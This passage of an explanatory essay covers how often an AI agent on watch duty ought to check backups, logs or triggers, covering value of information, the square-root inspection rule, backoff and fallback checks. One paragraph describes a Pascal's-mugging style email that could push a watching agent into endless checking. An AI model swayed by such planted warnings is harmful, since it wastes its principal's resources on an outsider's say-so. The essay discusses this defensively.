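- At 950 companies the emails work. About 349 of these companies have no fault and so hear nothing.

Of the 399 companies that have heard nothing, 32 have broken backups, or about 8%. If the emails were certain to work, the figure would be zero, so all of this risk comes from the 5% chance that they don't. The risk grows with time, from about 0.5% after 100 silent days to about 8% after 1,000. The probability that the emails don't work also rises during the silence, from 5% at the start to about 12.5% after 1,000 days. An agent that ignored the possibility that the emails might not work would instead have halved its estimate of the hazard rate over the same 1,000 days. Making one backup fail on purpose and checking for an email would show whether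 the emails work.

In the search for an intruder, a 5% chance that the log isn't recording properly limits how far empty checks can lower the probability that an intruder is there. If the log were certain to be working, ten independent empty checks would lower that probability from 20% to about 1 in 680,000. With a 5% chance of a faulty log, the probability never falls below about 1.2%, however many checks the agent makes.

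Past silence is also weaker evidence when conditions change. If the company upgrades its database software, 1,000 quiet days under the old version may be a poor guide to the new one. The agent can shrink a and b by the same factor, which keeps the estimate the same but lets new evidence change it faster. If upgrades themselves tend to cause faults, the agent needs a new comparison class, such as the first month after an upgrade at other companies. People or programs that know the agent is watching them may also be quiet for that reason.

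### Learning the odds from experience

People who learn the odds from their own experience tend to act as if rare events were less likely than they are. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004), 100 students chose between pairs of gambles for real money. Half read the payoffs and probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons, and each press showed one outcome drawn at random from that button's gamble. They could press as often as they liked before choosing.

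One problem resembles the decision whether to guard against a rare disaster. The students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which was slightly worse on average. Of those who read the odds, 36% chose the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned the odds by pressing buttons. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. All the differences were in the direction expected if the second group gave rare events too little weight, although one was not statistically significant.

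Small samples explain much of this. The students pressed the buttons a median of 15 times per problem, and 78% saw the rare event less often than its true probability would predict. This is normal for small samples. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% event, they will see an average of two events each, but 392 will see one or none and 323 will see three or more. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Hertwig and colleagues argued that recency also played a part, because the later half of a student's draws predicted 75% of choices, compared with 59% for the earlier half.

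Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that small samples explain almost the whole effect. According to prospect theory, a standard account of how people choose between gambles, people give small probabilities too much weight. When Fox and Hadar reanalysed the data using the frequencies each student had actually seen, most choices fitted that theory. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the probabilities. The estimates closely followed the frequencies the students had seen (median correlation 0.97).

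Later evidence suggests that small samples are only part of the explanation. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had people choose 100 times between a sure zero and a gamble that won 1 point 90% of the time and otherwise lost 10, for an average loss of 0.1 points. Participants saw both options' results after each round, so they would have seen about ten large losses by the end. They still chose the gamble 71% of the time. This result fits the recency explanation better than Fox and Hadar's, although repeated choices may differ from a single one.

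An agent that judges a risk from its own log of empty checks is in much the same position as the students with the buttons. Horowitz and Plonsky gave the same task to two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models chose the gamble between 74% and 90% of the time, depending on the model and how it received the history. They usually avoided the gamble right after a large loss, then went back to it a round later.

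Newer models trained to reason seem less prone to this. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models either the stated odds of a gamble or a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes. The format made a large difference to conversational models but only a modest one to reasoning models such as GPT-5.1. All the leading models in the comparison came closer to maximising the expected payoff when given the stated odds. Better reasoning also can't recover what a short log leaves out, and 100 daily backup tests will probably contain no fault. The agent's instructions should therefore state the estimated rate and the evidence behind it, so that the model doesn't have to infer the risk from a log of successful restores.

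## Working out what one more check is worth

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on the chance that there is something to find and on what anyone would do about it. *Information Value Theory* (1966), by the decision analyst Ronald Howard, shows how to price information with the example of a building company bidding for a government contract. The lowest bid wins, and a spy offers to reveal the lowest competing bid. The most the company should pay the spy is its expected profit if it learns that figure before bidding, minus its expected profit if it bids without knowing. Similarly, the value of the information from a check is the expected outcome of acting with it minus the expected outcome of acting without it.

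Suppose the agent searching a company's logs is looking for an intruder who would do $300,000 of damage if not found, and rebuilding every server would remove any intruder for $100,000. If there is a 20% chance of an intruder, doing nothing costs $60,000 on average. That is less than the rebuild, so a company that can't search its logs should leave its servers alone. If the agent first searches the logs, it has a 70% chance of finding an intruder if there is one. The company then has a 14% chance of finding an intruder and paying for the rebuild, which costs $14,000 on average, and a 6% chance of missing one, which costs $18,000 on average. The search lowers the expected cost from $60,000 to $32,000, so it is worth $28,000.

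Now suppose the intruder would do $2 million of damage. Doing nothing would cost an expected $400,000, so the company should rebuild even if it can't look. A pass that found nothing would lower the chance of an intruder to about 7%, but the expected damage would still be about $140,000, which is more than the rebuild costs. The company should rebuild whatever the agent finds, so the pass is worth nothing, even though it would greatly change the estimated risk. The pass is also worthless if the intruder would do only $50,000 of damage, because a rebuild would cost more than that even if the intruder were certainly there. A check has value only if at least one of its possible results would change what somebody does.

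### Why free information can't hurt an ideal reasoner

The pass through the logs was sometimes worth nothing, but its value was never negative. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that the same is true of any free observation by an ideal reasoner. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. According to Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, others had answered the question before Good. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage gave his own proof in 1954.

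The proof is short. Let f(j, k) be the expected payoff of action j if the check gives result k, multiplied by the chance of that result. Without looking, the reasoner has to pick one action for all results and can expect at most

max_j Σ_k f(j, k).

After looking, the reasoner can pick the best action for each result and expects

Σ_k max_j f(j, k).

The second amount is at least as large as the first, because someone who has looked can still choose the same action every time. The two are equal when the same action is best whatever the result, as with the $2 million intruder.

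In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow list the proof's assumptions. Looking must take no money, time or other resources and cause no missed opportunities. It must not affect the events that the payoffs depend on, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz similarly requires that learning the answer does not change the value of any action. The reasoner must maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and must update those probabilities correctly. The observation must also show exactly which of several non-overlapping possibilities is true.

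Ahmed and Salow use an imaginary clock to show how this last condition can fail. The clock is unmarked, and its one hand points in one of 60 directions. A quick look gives the position only to within one step. If the hand is at 53, the viewer can't rule out 52 or 54. Two of those three numbers are even, so the viewer thinks an even number is twice as likely as an odd one, pays 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 on even, and loses. When the hand is at an even number, the viewer bets on odd and also loses, so a person who is about to be offered such bets does better not to look. Philosophers disagree about whether a glance gives this kind of evidence. The other counterexample is a person who values certainty more than expected utility theory allows, and who may want to avoid information that would tempt them out of a safe choice.

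Real AI agents are far from ideal, and one that handles evidence badly can do worse by checking, even when the check takes no time or resources. In Liu and Gabriel's board game, reminders to consider checking helped agents complete more errands but also more than doubled their wrong actions.

Ahmed and Salow propose a weaker principle that avoids both counterexamples. Under it, making an action depend on the answer to a question is rational whenever one can do so for free, even without learning the answer. In the backup example, a script that replaces an expired encryption key whenever a test restore fails would make the repair depend on the state of the backups, even if neither the agent nor the principal saw the test result.

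### The value of a single check

On most watches, a check changes what happens only if it reveals an event that nobody has discovered yet. Leaving false alarms aside for the moment, the net value of a check is therefore

q × d × L − c,

where q is the chance that an undiscovered event exists, d is the detection probability, L is the loss avoided by finding the event now, and c is the cost of the check.

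Suppose one day has passed since the last successful test of the company's backups. The chance that a fault has arisen since then is 1 in 1,000, and a test restore would certainly reveal it, so q is 0.001 and d is 1. L depends on what the agent would do if it didn't test now. If it would give up the watch, the company would find the fault 30 days after it began. On average it began half a day ago, so testing now avoids 29.5 days of exposure at $2,000 a day, or $59,000. The test is therefore worth 0.001 times $59,000, or $59. But if the agent would test tomorrow anyway, testing now avoids only one day of exposure and is worth $2.

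| What the agent would do otherwise | Exposure avoided if there is a fault | Value of testing now | Value minus the 50-cent cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never test again | 29.5 days | $59.00 | $58.50 |
| Test in a week | 7 days | $14.00 | $13.50 |
| Test tomorrow | 1 day | $2.00 | $1.50 |
| Test in an hour | 1 hour | $0.08 | −$0.42 |

Whether a check is worth making therefore depends on the alternative, and comparing it with the wrong one can be expensive. An agent that compared every test with giving up would find another test worthwhile 12 minutes after the last, when the chance of a new fault times $60,000 reaches 50 cents. It would spend $60 a day on tests, as much as the whole loss the watch is meant to prevent.

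The opposite mistake is to compare testing now with testing an hour later, and then not run the later test either. The alternative has to be something the agent will actually do. Otherwise, the agent could repeat the same reasoning each hour and keep putting the test off. With these numbers, it would do so for about six days, until the chance of a fault had grown enough to make even one hour's delay cost 50 cents.

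L also depends on how soon anyone can act. If nobody can repair the backups before Monday morning, finding a fault on Saturday saves no more than finding it just before work starts on Monday. Even a check that uses few resources is worth little if d is close to zero, as with the script that only confirms that the backup file exists.

### Judging a monitor by what its alarms achieve

The same reasoning applies when one program watches another. A restart monitor looks for signs that an AI agent is going to fail at its task. When it raises the alarm, the software abandons the attempt and starts a new one with the remaining budget. Jain and Vedam (2026) argue in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* that people should judge such monitors by how much the restarts help, because accuracy alone can't show whether they do.

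Their argument can be illustrated with 1,000 attempts, half of which would fail if left alone. A monitor that is right 90% of the time flags 450 of the 500 failures and wrongly flags 50 of the 500 successes. If a fresh attempt succeeds 80% of the time, restarting the flagged attempts turns 360 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures, which raises the success rate by 35 percentage points. If a fresh attempt never succeeds, restarting loses all 50 wrongly flagged successes, which lowers the success rate by five points. With the same 90% accuracy, restarting therefore helps only if fresh attempts succeed more than 10% of the time.

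Jain and Vedam also studied 194 runs of a coding agent on 19 bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library. They began with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, giving each model five attempts at each of seven bugs and up to 30 model calls per attempt. From these records, they estimated how often each model would have succeeded if the agent had abandoned every unfinished attempt after 16 calls and started afresh. Luna's success rate would have risen from 82.86% to 85.14%. DeepSeek often needed more than 16 calls, and its rate would have fallen from 68.57% to 26.29%.

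Luna's gain came entirely from one failed attempt at a bug that it had solved in its other four tries, and the gain did not recur on 12 further bugs. By the same estimates, restarting after call 16 would not have helped on those 12 even with a perfect monitor. Luna solved seven of them within 15 calls every time, so those attempts needed no restart. On the other five, no attempt succeeded within 14 calls, and a restarted attempt would have had only 14 calls.

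Jain and Vedam also tested whether they could tell from the records if restarting was better or worse than carrying on for a given bug, model and moment. They could not tell in any of the 103 comparisons where an attempt was still running. This is unsurprising, because they had five attempts per bug and used a strict test. To show that an option succeeds less than 10% of the time, their method needs 42 failures in a row if they make a single comparison, or 90 in a row for each comparison if they test all 156 they had defined.

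The study tested a fixed cut-off rather than a trained monitor, and all the bugs came from one project. The case for judging monitors by the decisions they improve therefore rests mainly on the arithmetic. The runs add an example of how a restart rule chosen for one model can fail on another.

### Five hundred empty checks

The next check can have a high expected value even if the past yield, which is what the checks have found so far, is zero. Suppose that the backup agent has run 500 daily tests at a total cost of $250 and found nothing. This doesn't show that checking is useless. At one fault per 1,000 days, there is a 61% chance of finding nothing in 500 days, even if the tests are well worth running. Finding a single fault would save about $59,000, enough to pay for 118,000 tests, or more than 300 years of daily testing.

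The $250 is a sunk cost. The company can't get it back whatever it does next, so the agent shouldn't stop because of it or carry on in the hope of getting something for the money. The agent should still use the 500 results as evidence. If its first estimate was weighted as though it had seen one fault in 1,000 days, 500 days without a fault lower the estimated rate to 1 in 1,500. A test today instead of tomorrow is then worth $1.33, down from $2, and a test today instead of giving up is worth about $39. It would take 3,000 days without a fault, or more than eight years, for the value of testing today instead of tomorrow to fall to 50 cents. Even then, it would make sense to test less often rather than stop.

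The objection is much stronger when the target may or may not be there already, because each empty search lowers q permanently, which a successful test restore can't do. In the search for the $300,000 intruder, the first pass through the logs was worth $28,000. If each pass can catch what earlier ones missed, a second pass after an empty first one is worth about $9,800, a third about $3,100 and a fourth about $940. The fourth isn't worth making if a pass takes $1,000 of an analyst's time.

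### Costs that don't appear on the bill

The c in the formula stands for everything a check uses up, including the price of the computation. Each result that stays in the agent's context also makes every later check more expensive, and may contribute to the agent losing track of its original instructions.

Shorter records avoid much of this burden. Jain and Vedam show that a shorter record loses no value as long as it never combines situations that call for different actions. For the backup agent, the time of the last successful restore and the number of tests so far may be enough. A record that merged "restore succeeded" with "restore did not run" would be too short, because the two call for different actions.

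A check can also put a load on the system it is meant to protect. A test restore, for example, uses disks and network capacity and may slow down the service for customers. Jain and Vedam point out that when a check changes the thing being watched or uses up a limited budget, one has to recalculate the value of each action for the new situation.

Checking may also intrude on privacy. An agent that searches a mailbox every hour for news of a parcel may read unrelated private messages. A filter that passes on only the courier's emails would expose much less.

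False alarms add to the cost of a check. If a check reports an event with probability f when there is none, and each false alarm costs F, the added cost is (1 − q) × f × F on average. Suppose 1 in 100 tests of sound backups fails for a reason unrelated to the backup, and an engineer spends $100 worth of time finding this out. Each test then costs about $1 more, so the net value of the daily test falls from $1.50 to about 50 cents. False alarms may also make people respond more slowly to the next alarm.

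### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The formula multiplies a probability by a loss, so a large enough loss can justify almost any check, however unlikely the event. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) asks whether we should make significant sacrifices to lower the chance of an extremely bad outcome very slightly. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that we should if the outcome is bad enough.

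*Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (Smith, 2022) describes a stranger who demands Smith's wallet and threatens to order a nuclear strike that would kill billions if Smith refuses. Smith doesn't believe the threat, but even a one-in-a-billion chance that it is real amounts to several expected deaths, so under expected utility theory, Smith should hand over the wallet. An AI agent on watch is exposed to the same trick, because anyone can email it a warning that a catastrophe will happen unless it checks a certain page every second.

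One remedy is to ignore very small risks, as people do when they drive to the shops without considering a fatal crash. In the version Smith describes, the decision-maker ignores every outcome with a probability below a threshold, scales up the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and calculates expected utility as usual.

A threshold can give absurd results close to the line, however. If it is one in a million, a chance just below that of losing a whole city counts for nothing, while a chance just above it of losing a garden shed counts in full. The result also depends on how finely one divides up the outcomes. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) points out that some gambles consist entirely of improbable outcomes, none of which one should intuitively ignore. (Nicolausian discounting is another name for ignoring small probabilities, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli.)

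This problem arises in a watch when checks are frequent. The chance of a backup fault in any minute is about 1 in 1.4 million. An agent that tested every minute and ignored chances below one in a million would dismiss each test as pointless, although the chance of a fault within a year is about 31%. A forum post, *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, suggests combining small probabilities before applying the threshold. For a watch, that means applying the threshold to the whole watch rather than to any single check.

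Another remedy is to cap the loss. This makes sense for a company's own money, since it can't lose more than it has, but is harder to defend for harm to people. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) doubt that more years of suffering are less bad because there have already been many. A cap on total value also makes decisions depend on irrelevant facts. If enough good things had happened in remote galaxies long ago, total value might already be near its upper limit, and helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would count for almost nothing.

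The case for following expected value rests largely on problems with these alternatives. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a devil who offers someone certain to live one more year a 99.9% chance of ten years instead. The devil then keeps offering to multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting any extra life is below 1 in 10²¹. They prove that every theory must either accept such long shots, sometimes refuse any increase in a payoff, however large, to avoid a tiny drop in its probability, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A similar problem arises for losses. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* concludes that accepting the long shots is the most plausible option.

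Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, says that it is hard to find a rule that dismisses mainstream projects for protecting the long-term future without also weakening the case for seatbelts or safer nuclear reactors. Even so, Kokotajlo calls it naive to put a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of preventing human extinction ahead of everything else.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, keep standard decision theory and resist the stranger in another way. They compare the threat to Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God because the reward is infinite if he exists. A familiar objection to the wager is that there are many possible gods, who might reward different beliefs. There are also many possible muggers, so one far-fetched story shouldn't decide the matter just because someone told it. On a watch, money spent checking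 for one remote disaster can't be spent guarding against others, and the check itself may have a tiny chance of causing a disaster.

This philosophical dispute matters for few watches, since a fault that happens once in 1,000 days is far too likely to ignore. When the probability is tiny, its estimate is usually the weakest part of the calculation. Hardly anyone has the data to tell one in a billion from one in a trillion, yet the expected loss is a thousand times larger in the first case. A practical answer is for the principal to set limits in advance on how large a loss the agent should count and how much it may spend. The agent can report new evidence about the stakes, but it shouldn't raise those limits because of something it reads in the mailbox or web page it is watching.

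## Choosing how often to check

The value of a check depends on when the next one would come, so an agent can't estimate that value without assuming some schedule. For a lasting fault that is equally likely to begin at any moment, a short formula gives the best schedule.

### The square-root rule

Suppose the agent checks every T days. Each check costs c, the hazard rate is λ per day, and each day that a fault goes undetected costs v. The agent then spends c/T a day on checks. A fault begins on average halfway between two checks, so it lasts T/2 days before the agent finds it and costs vT/2. The total cost per day is

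c/T + λvT/2.

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −c/T² + λv/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

T = √(2c/(λv)).

For the company's backups, c is $0.50, λ is 0.001 and v is $2,000, so T is √0.5 ≈ 0.71 days, or about 17 hours.

| Interval between tests | Tests, per day | Expected loss, per day | Total, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $12.00 | $0.04 | $12.04 |
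| 6 hours | $2.00 | $0.25 | $2.25 |
| 17 hours | $0.71 | $0.71 | $1.41 |
| 1 day | $0.50 | $1.00 | $1.50 |
| 1 week | $0.07 | $7.00 | $7.07 |
| No tests | $0.00 | $60.00 | $60.00 |

A daily test costs only nine cents a day more than the best schedule and is easier to fit around the nightly copying.

Because of the square root, a poor estimate of the hazard rate does limited damage. If the true rate is 1 in 250 rather than 1 in 1,000, the best interval is 8.5 hours, and a company that kept testing every 17 hours would pay $3.54 a day instead of $2.83. Even if the agent mistook the rule-of-three ceiling of 3% a day for the real rate, it would test every three hours and cost the company about $4 a day, far less than $60.

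Engineers faced this problem with equipment that sits idle until an emergency. A hospital's standby generator, like a backup, can fail without anyone noticing until the power goes off. In 1963, Barlow, Hunter and Proschan worked out the best times to check such equipment. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, sets out their model and derives the square-root rule as an approximation to it. For the backups, the exact equation gives an interval about seven seconds shorter than the rule does. The chapter points out that a shop deciding how often to reorder stock uses the same formula, with the cost of placing an order in place of c and the cost of storage in place of v.

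The chapter also covers an owner who would rather limit the risk than put a price on it. With a check every T days, the chance that there is an undetected fault at a random moment is about λT/2. If the company wanted at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding its backups broken when it needed them, it would have to test every two days.

### Comparing the interval with the backstop delay

The same formula shows whether to keep watch at all. At the best interval, the two terms are equal, so the total cost is twice λvT/2, or λvT a day. Without a watch, each fault lasts for the backstop delay B, so faults cost λvB a day. A watch is therefore worth keeping when the best interval is shorter than the backstop delay.

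For the backups, 17 hours is far shorter than 30 days. But if each test cost $1,000 of an engineer's time, the best interval would be about 32 days, and the company would do better to skip the tests and let the fault come to light by itself. Testing less often would not help, because a test every 60 days would bring the total to about $62 a day, compared with $60 for no tests. The company would break even at $900 a test.

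That figure assumes that a fault always surfaces after exactly 30 days. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* covers the more realistic case where this delay is random. If a hidden fault is equally likely to surface on any given day and takes 30 days on average, the break-even price doubles to $1,800, because some faults would otherwise stay hidden for months.

### Checks that sometimes miss

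If a check has a detection probability d below 1, the agent may need several checks to find a fault. The first check comes T/2 after the fault begins, on average, and an average of (1 − d)/d further checks follow, each T later. The mean delay is therefore

T/2 + T(1 − d)/d = T(1/d − 1/2),

and the best interval becomes √(c/(λv(1/d − 1/2))). If a test restore caught only half of all faults, the company should run one about every 10 hours, and its total cost would rise from $1.41 to $2.45 a day.

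The same algebra can compare two kinds of check. The lowest achievable cost depends on c(2/d − 1), so a check that misses half of all faults is better than a perfect one if it costs less than a third as much. A five-cent test that catches half the faults, run every three hours, would lower the total to about 77 cents a day.

All this assumes that each check has a new chance of catching what the last one missed. A script that only looks for the backup file will keep missing the same problems, however often it runs. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for scheduling tests that take time and can miss failures, whatever pattern the failures follow.

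### When the hazard rate changes

The hazard rate is often not constant, because parts wear out and new software becomes more stable. Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* (1974) handles this by treating checks as so frequent that they form a continuous flow, then finding the best density of checks at each moment. The result is the same square-root rule, but with the current hazard rate instead of a fixed one. If the hazard rate quadruples, the gap between checks should halve.

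*Inspection Policies* works through an example in which the hazard rises in proportion to age and a check costs as much as ten days of undetected failure (taking the time unit as a day). The best first check comes after about 206 days, the second 102 days later and the third 85 days after that. By the fourteenth check, the gap is 47 days. Keller's shortcut puts the first check too early, at 178 days, but places the fourteenth within 1% of the best time. Keller also derived a schedule that minimizes the worst-case expected cost when the failure probability is unknown.

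When the hazard is falling, the agent should instead check often at first and then less often. Suppose an upgrade to the company's database software raises the chance of a backup fault to 1 in 50 on the first day, and it then falls back to 1 in 1,000 a day. The agent should start with a test about every four hours and lengthen the gap to 17 hours.

When there is a due date, the hazard stays close to zero for most of the wait and then climbs steeply. Suppose a computation always takes 7.5 to 8.5 hours, each hour of delay in noticing the result costs $6, and each check costs five cents. Checks before 7.5 hours can't find a result. At 7.5 hours, the rule gives a gap of about eight minutes between checks, which shrinks to about four by 8 hours and 15 minutes. A job still running after 8.5 hours has probably hung.

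Brief events follow a different rule because the agent can miss them entirely. If a share price dips for ten minutes about once every 100 hours, and catching a dip is worth $20, checks at least ten minutes apart each have a 1-in-600 chance of catching one. Each check is then worth about 3.3 cents. If a check costs one cent, the agent should check every ten minutes, which catches every dip. If a check costs five cents, the agent shouldn't check at all, because even checking hourly would lose money, only more slowly. So if all the dips last equally long, and catching one early is worth no more than catching it late, the agent should either check at intervals equal to the length of a dip or never check. A regular schedule also lets people or programs that know it act between checks.

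### Exponential backoff

Programmers often use exponential backoff, which makes software wait longer after each failed attempt, usually twice as long. This makes sense for a program trying to reach an overloaded server, because each attempt adds to the load. An agent's checks usually don't affect the event it is watching for, so there must be some other reason to use backoff.

If a fault is lasting and its hazard is constant, there is almost no reason to lengthen the gap after each clean check. If the backup agent began with a 17-hour gap and doubled it after every successful restore, the gap would exceed the 30-day backstop delay within seven weeks. The seventh test would fall on day 90 and the next on day 180. Between them, the company would lose about $50 a day, nearly as much as with no watch. A long clean record justifies a slightly longer gap, because it lowers the estimated hazard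 rate. With the earlier starting estimate, which is equivalent to having seen one fault in 1,000 days, the best interval grows from 17 hours to 24 after 1,000 quiet days.

Backoff does even worse when the event has a due date. In the eight-hour computation example, an agent that first checked after one minute and then kept doubling the gap would make eight useless checks in the first 4 hours and 15 minutes, and its next check would come at 8 hours and 31 minutes. It would notice the result 31 minutes late on average, for a total cost of about $3.55, compared with about 50 cents for the schedule that follows the hazard. When events are brief, backoff soon stretches the gap beyond the event's length, and the agent then misses most of the events it could have caught.

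Backoff works better when the hazard is falling, but even then the gap between checks should usually grow more slowly than by doubling. Under Keller's formula, gaps that grow by a constant factor are best only if the hazard falls with the square of the time elapsed, so that it drops to a quarter each time the wait doubles. An event with such a hazard may well never happen. Replies to some emails may follow this pattern.

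Doubling the gap is also reasonable when the agent has no idea how long a wait will last and a delay matters only in proportion to the wait. An agent that starts with a one-minute gap needs 11 checks to cover a 24-hour job. It may notice the end 10 hours late, but always within about twice the job's length. If 10 hours is too late, the agent needs an upper limit on the gap. The wait_for tool that Maldaner and colleagues tested caps the gap between page reloads at eight minutes, and Claude Code's self-paced loop caps its gap at an hour. According to Anthropic, that loop also prints its chosen delay and the reason after each round, so a user can see if the agent is checking too rarely.

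### When the cost of a check depends on the interval

The square-root rule treats c as fixed, but an AI agent's next check can cost far more if it waits slightly too long. Model providers keep recently processed text in a cache for a limited time and charge much less to reread it. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that these discounted rereads still made up as much as 73% of the cost of long sessions.

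The paper also reproduces the instructions that Claude Code gives its model for choosing a delay. The cache lasts five minutes by default, and the instructions warn against waiting exactly that long, since the agent would pay to reread its full context in exchange for only a slightly longer wait. They suggest 4.5 minutes or less for active polling, and at least 20 minutes otherwise.

At the prices that Park and colleagues list for Claude Opus 5.5, rereading 100,000 tokens costs about 2 cents from the cache and 55 cents after the cache has lapsed. Checking every 4.5 minutes, before the cache lapses, would cost about 29 cents an hour. Checking every five minutes would cost $6.60 an hour, and every 20 minutes $1.65. With a context this large, checking every 4.5 minutes is cheaper than the occasional checks the instructions recommend for idle periods, although each check also adds to the record.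 Starting a fresh session with a short prompt avoids the problem, and the usual advice to check only occasionally during idle periods then applies.

### Letting the event wake the agent

An event trigger removes the need to choose an interval. Some component still has to recognise the event, but recent work suggests that it need not be a large language model.

The screen watcher built by Su and colleagues is a model with 0.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It answers 16 fixed questions, such as whether the page is still loading or a dialog box has appeared. Ordinary code compares the answers with set thresholds and decides whether to wake the main agent. Pages can pause while loading, so the researchers trained the model on recordings that showed what the screen did next. On 100 desktop tasks, the agent's success rate was 68.0% with the watcher and 66.3% without it,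 so the watcher saved time without lowering the success rate. On 49 tasks with web pages that change by themselves, the success rate rose from 39.5% to 44.2%. But these waits last only seconds, and the watcher can only recognise what is visible on the screen.

*Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that follow a person's work on a computer and offer help unasked. The demonstration for one such assistant calls a language model every 15 seconds, or 240 times an hour, even if it never has anything to offer. The researchers replaced those calls with a small model that represents the person's activity as a network of events linked to files, applications and web pages. The small model takes 11 milliseconds per event, and it recognized when help was needed, and when it wasn't, better than any of the language-model triggers they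 tried.

With the small model in charge, the quality score of the suggestions rose by an average of 16.7 points across 14 language models. Better timing accounted for only a small part of that gain, since the average score fell by just 3.2 points when the researchers had the assistant make a suggestion at every event and kept everything else the same. Most moments in the training data called for help, so the study can't show how well such a model would pick out one event in a thousand quiet days.

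### Why a trigger needs a fallback check

A trigger that has stopped working looks the same as one with nothing to report, as GitLab found when its mail server rejected the warnings about its backups. Google's *Push Notifications*, a guide to having Gmail alert software to new mail, says that notifications normally arrive within seconds but that Gmail may delay or drop them in extreme situations. Gmail also drops any beyond one per second for a given user. Google advises programmers to have their software check periodically when no notifications have arrived for a while. Nylas' *gmail push notifications*, a guide from a company that sells email software, describes a more ordinary failure. A Gmail subscription lasts at most seven days, and if a program doesn't renew it in time, the notifications stop without an error message.

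The fallback check can be much less frequent than ordinary polling, because harm comes only if the trigger fails and the event then happens as well. Say that the trigger fails at a rate of μ per day, and that each fallback check, at intervals of T, reveals both a dead trigger and any event it missed. If the trigger dies when there are s days to go before the next check, the expected loss from an event in those days is λvs²/2. Averaging over all the times at which the trigger might die gives a total cost per day of

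c/T + μλvT²/6,

which is lowest at T = ∛(3c/(μλv)).

Suppose the company had an alarm that reported broken backups at once but failed about once in 200 days. The agent would then need to run a test restore only about every five days, instead of every 17 hours. Tests and expected losses would together cost about 14 cents a day, a tenth of the cost of polling alone. Without these tests, the alarm would eventually fail unnoticed, and from then on the company would face the full loss of $60 a day. The formula assumes that the alarm worked to begin with, so the agent should test it when setting it up.

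Agent software already combines triggers with slow checks. Su and colleagues' watcher checks an unchanging screen from time to time, and their software wakes the agent after a maximum wait regardless of what the watcher reports. Under Claude Code's instructions, the model should not poll for background work, because the software will wake it when the work finishes. It should still schedule a check at least 20 minutes ahead in case the work hangs or the notification never comes.

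Exponential backoff would also be a mistake for fallback checks, because the longer a trigger stays silent, the more likely it is to have stopped working.

### Several watches under one budget

An agent with several watches may not be able to afford the best interval for each. If all of them look for lasting faults, the cheapest solution is to lengthen every interval by the same factor. Suppose the company also keeps an archive whose backups fail just as often but cost only $20 a day when broken. The archive's best interval is about seven days, so it needs a tenth as many tests for a hundredth of the potential loss. Testing both systems at their best intervals would cost 78 cents a day. If the agent can spend only 39 cents a day, it should double both intervals, to 34 hours and 14 days.

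Ecologists face a similar problem when they look for invasive species at many sites. *Optimal surveillance and eradication of invasive species in heterogeneous landscapes* (Epanchin-Niell, Haight and colleagues, 2012) found that total costs can be much lower when planners account for how sites differ in sampling cost and in how often new populations establish themselves. The model also accounts for populations growing before anyone finds them. When damage accelerates in this way, checks should be more frequent than the square-root rule suggests, because the rule assumes that every day of delay does the same damage.

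Some agents have to divide a fixed number of checks among many errands that come and go. In *When Should Agents Check External State?*, Di, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a system for this called BudgetPM and tested it mainly on Liu and Gabriel's board game, where agents must look up many of the cues. A language model turns the instructions into structured records, but a simple statistical model (a logistic regression) selects which sources to check at each step. Ordinary code then enforces the limit on checks.

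BudgetPM has two policies. Static chooses checks based only on whether they would improve the agent's current decision. The researchers trained it by replaying recorded weeks with and without the result of each check. Sequential can also save checks for later. The researchers worked out the best schedule for each recorded week in hindsight, then trained the model to imitate those schedules using only information available at the time.

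An agent that made every relevant check made 195 a week and scored 82.0 out of 100 on the game's overall measure. Static scored the same with 113 checks a week (42% fewer), 81.9 with 89 (54% fewer), and 77.1 with 31. Most of the 195 checks therefore made no difference to what the agent did.

The researchers then cut the limit to 10 or 21 checks a week and compared Sequential with four rules designed by hand, in two sets of 30 simulated weeks:

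- Checking at regular intervals scored 8 to 14 points lower than Sequential.
- Giving priority to the clock when an errand's time window opened came within 1.9 to 2.6 points. To match Sequential, this rule needed 19% to 50% more checks.
- Adding backoff to the previous rule, so that the agent waited longer before returning to a source that had not changed, lowered the score in all four comparisons, by 0.3 to 0.8 points.
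- Adjusting Static's standard for a worthwhile check to the remaining budget came within 0.4 to 1.2 points, and one of the four differences was small enough to be chance.

The backoff result is informative because the version tested was mild. It multiplied the gap between checks by 1.5 each time, up to a maximum of four steps. This setting had performed best of several tried on other weeks.

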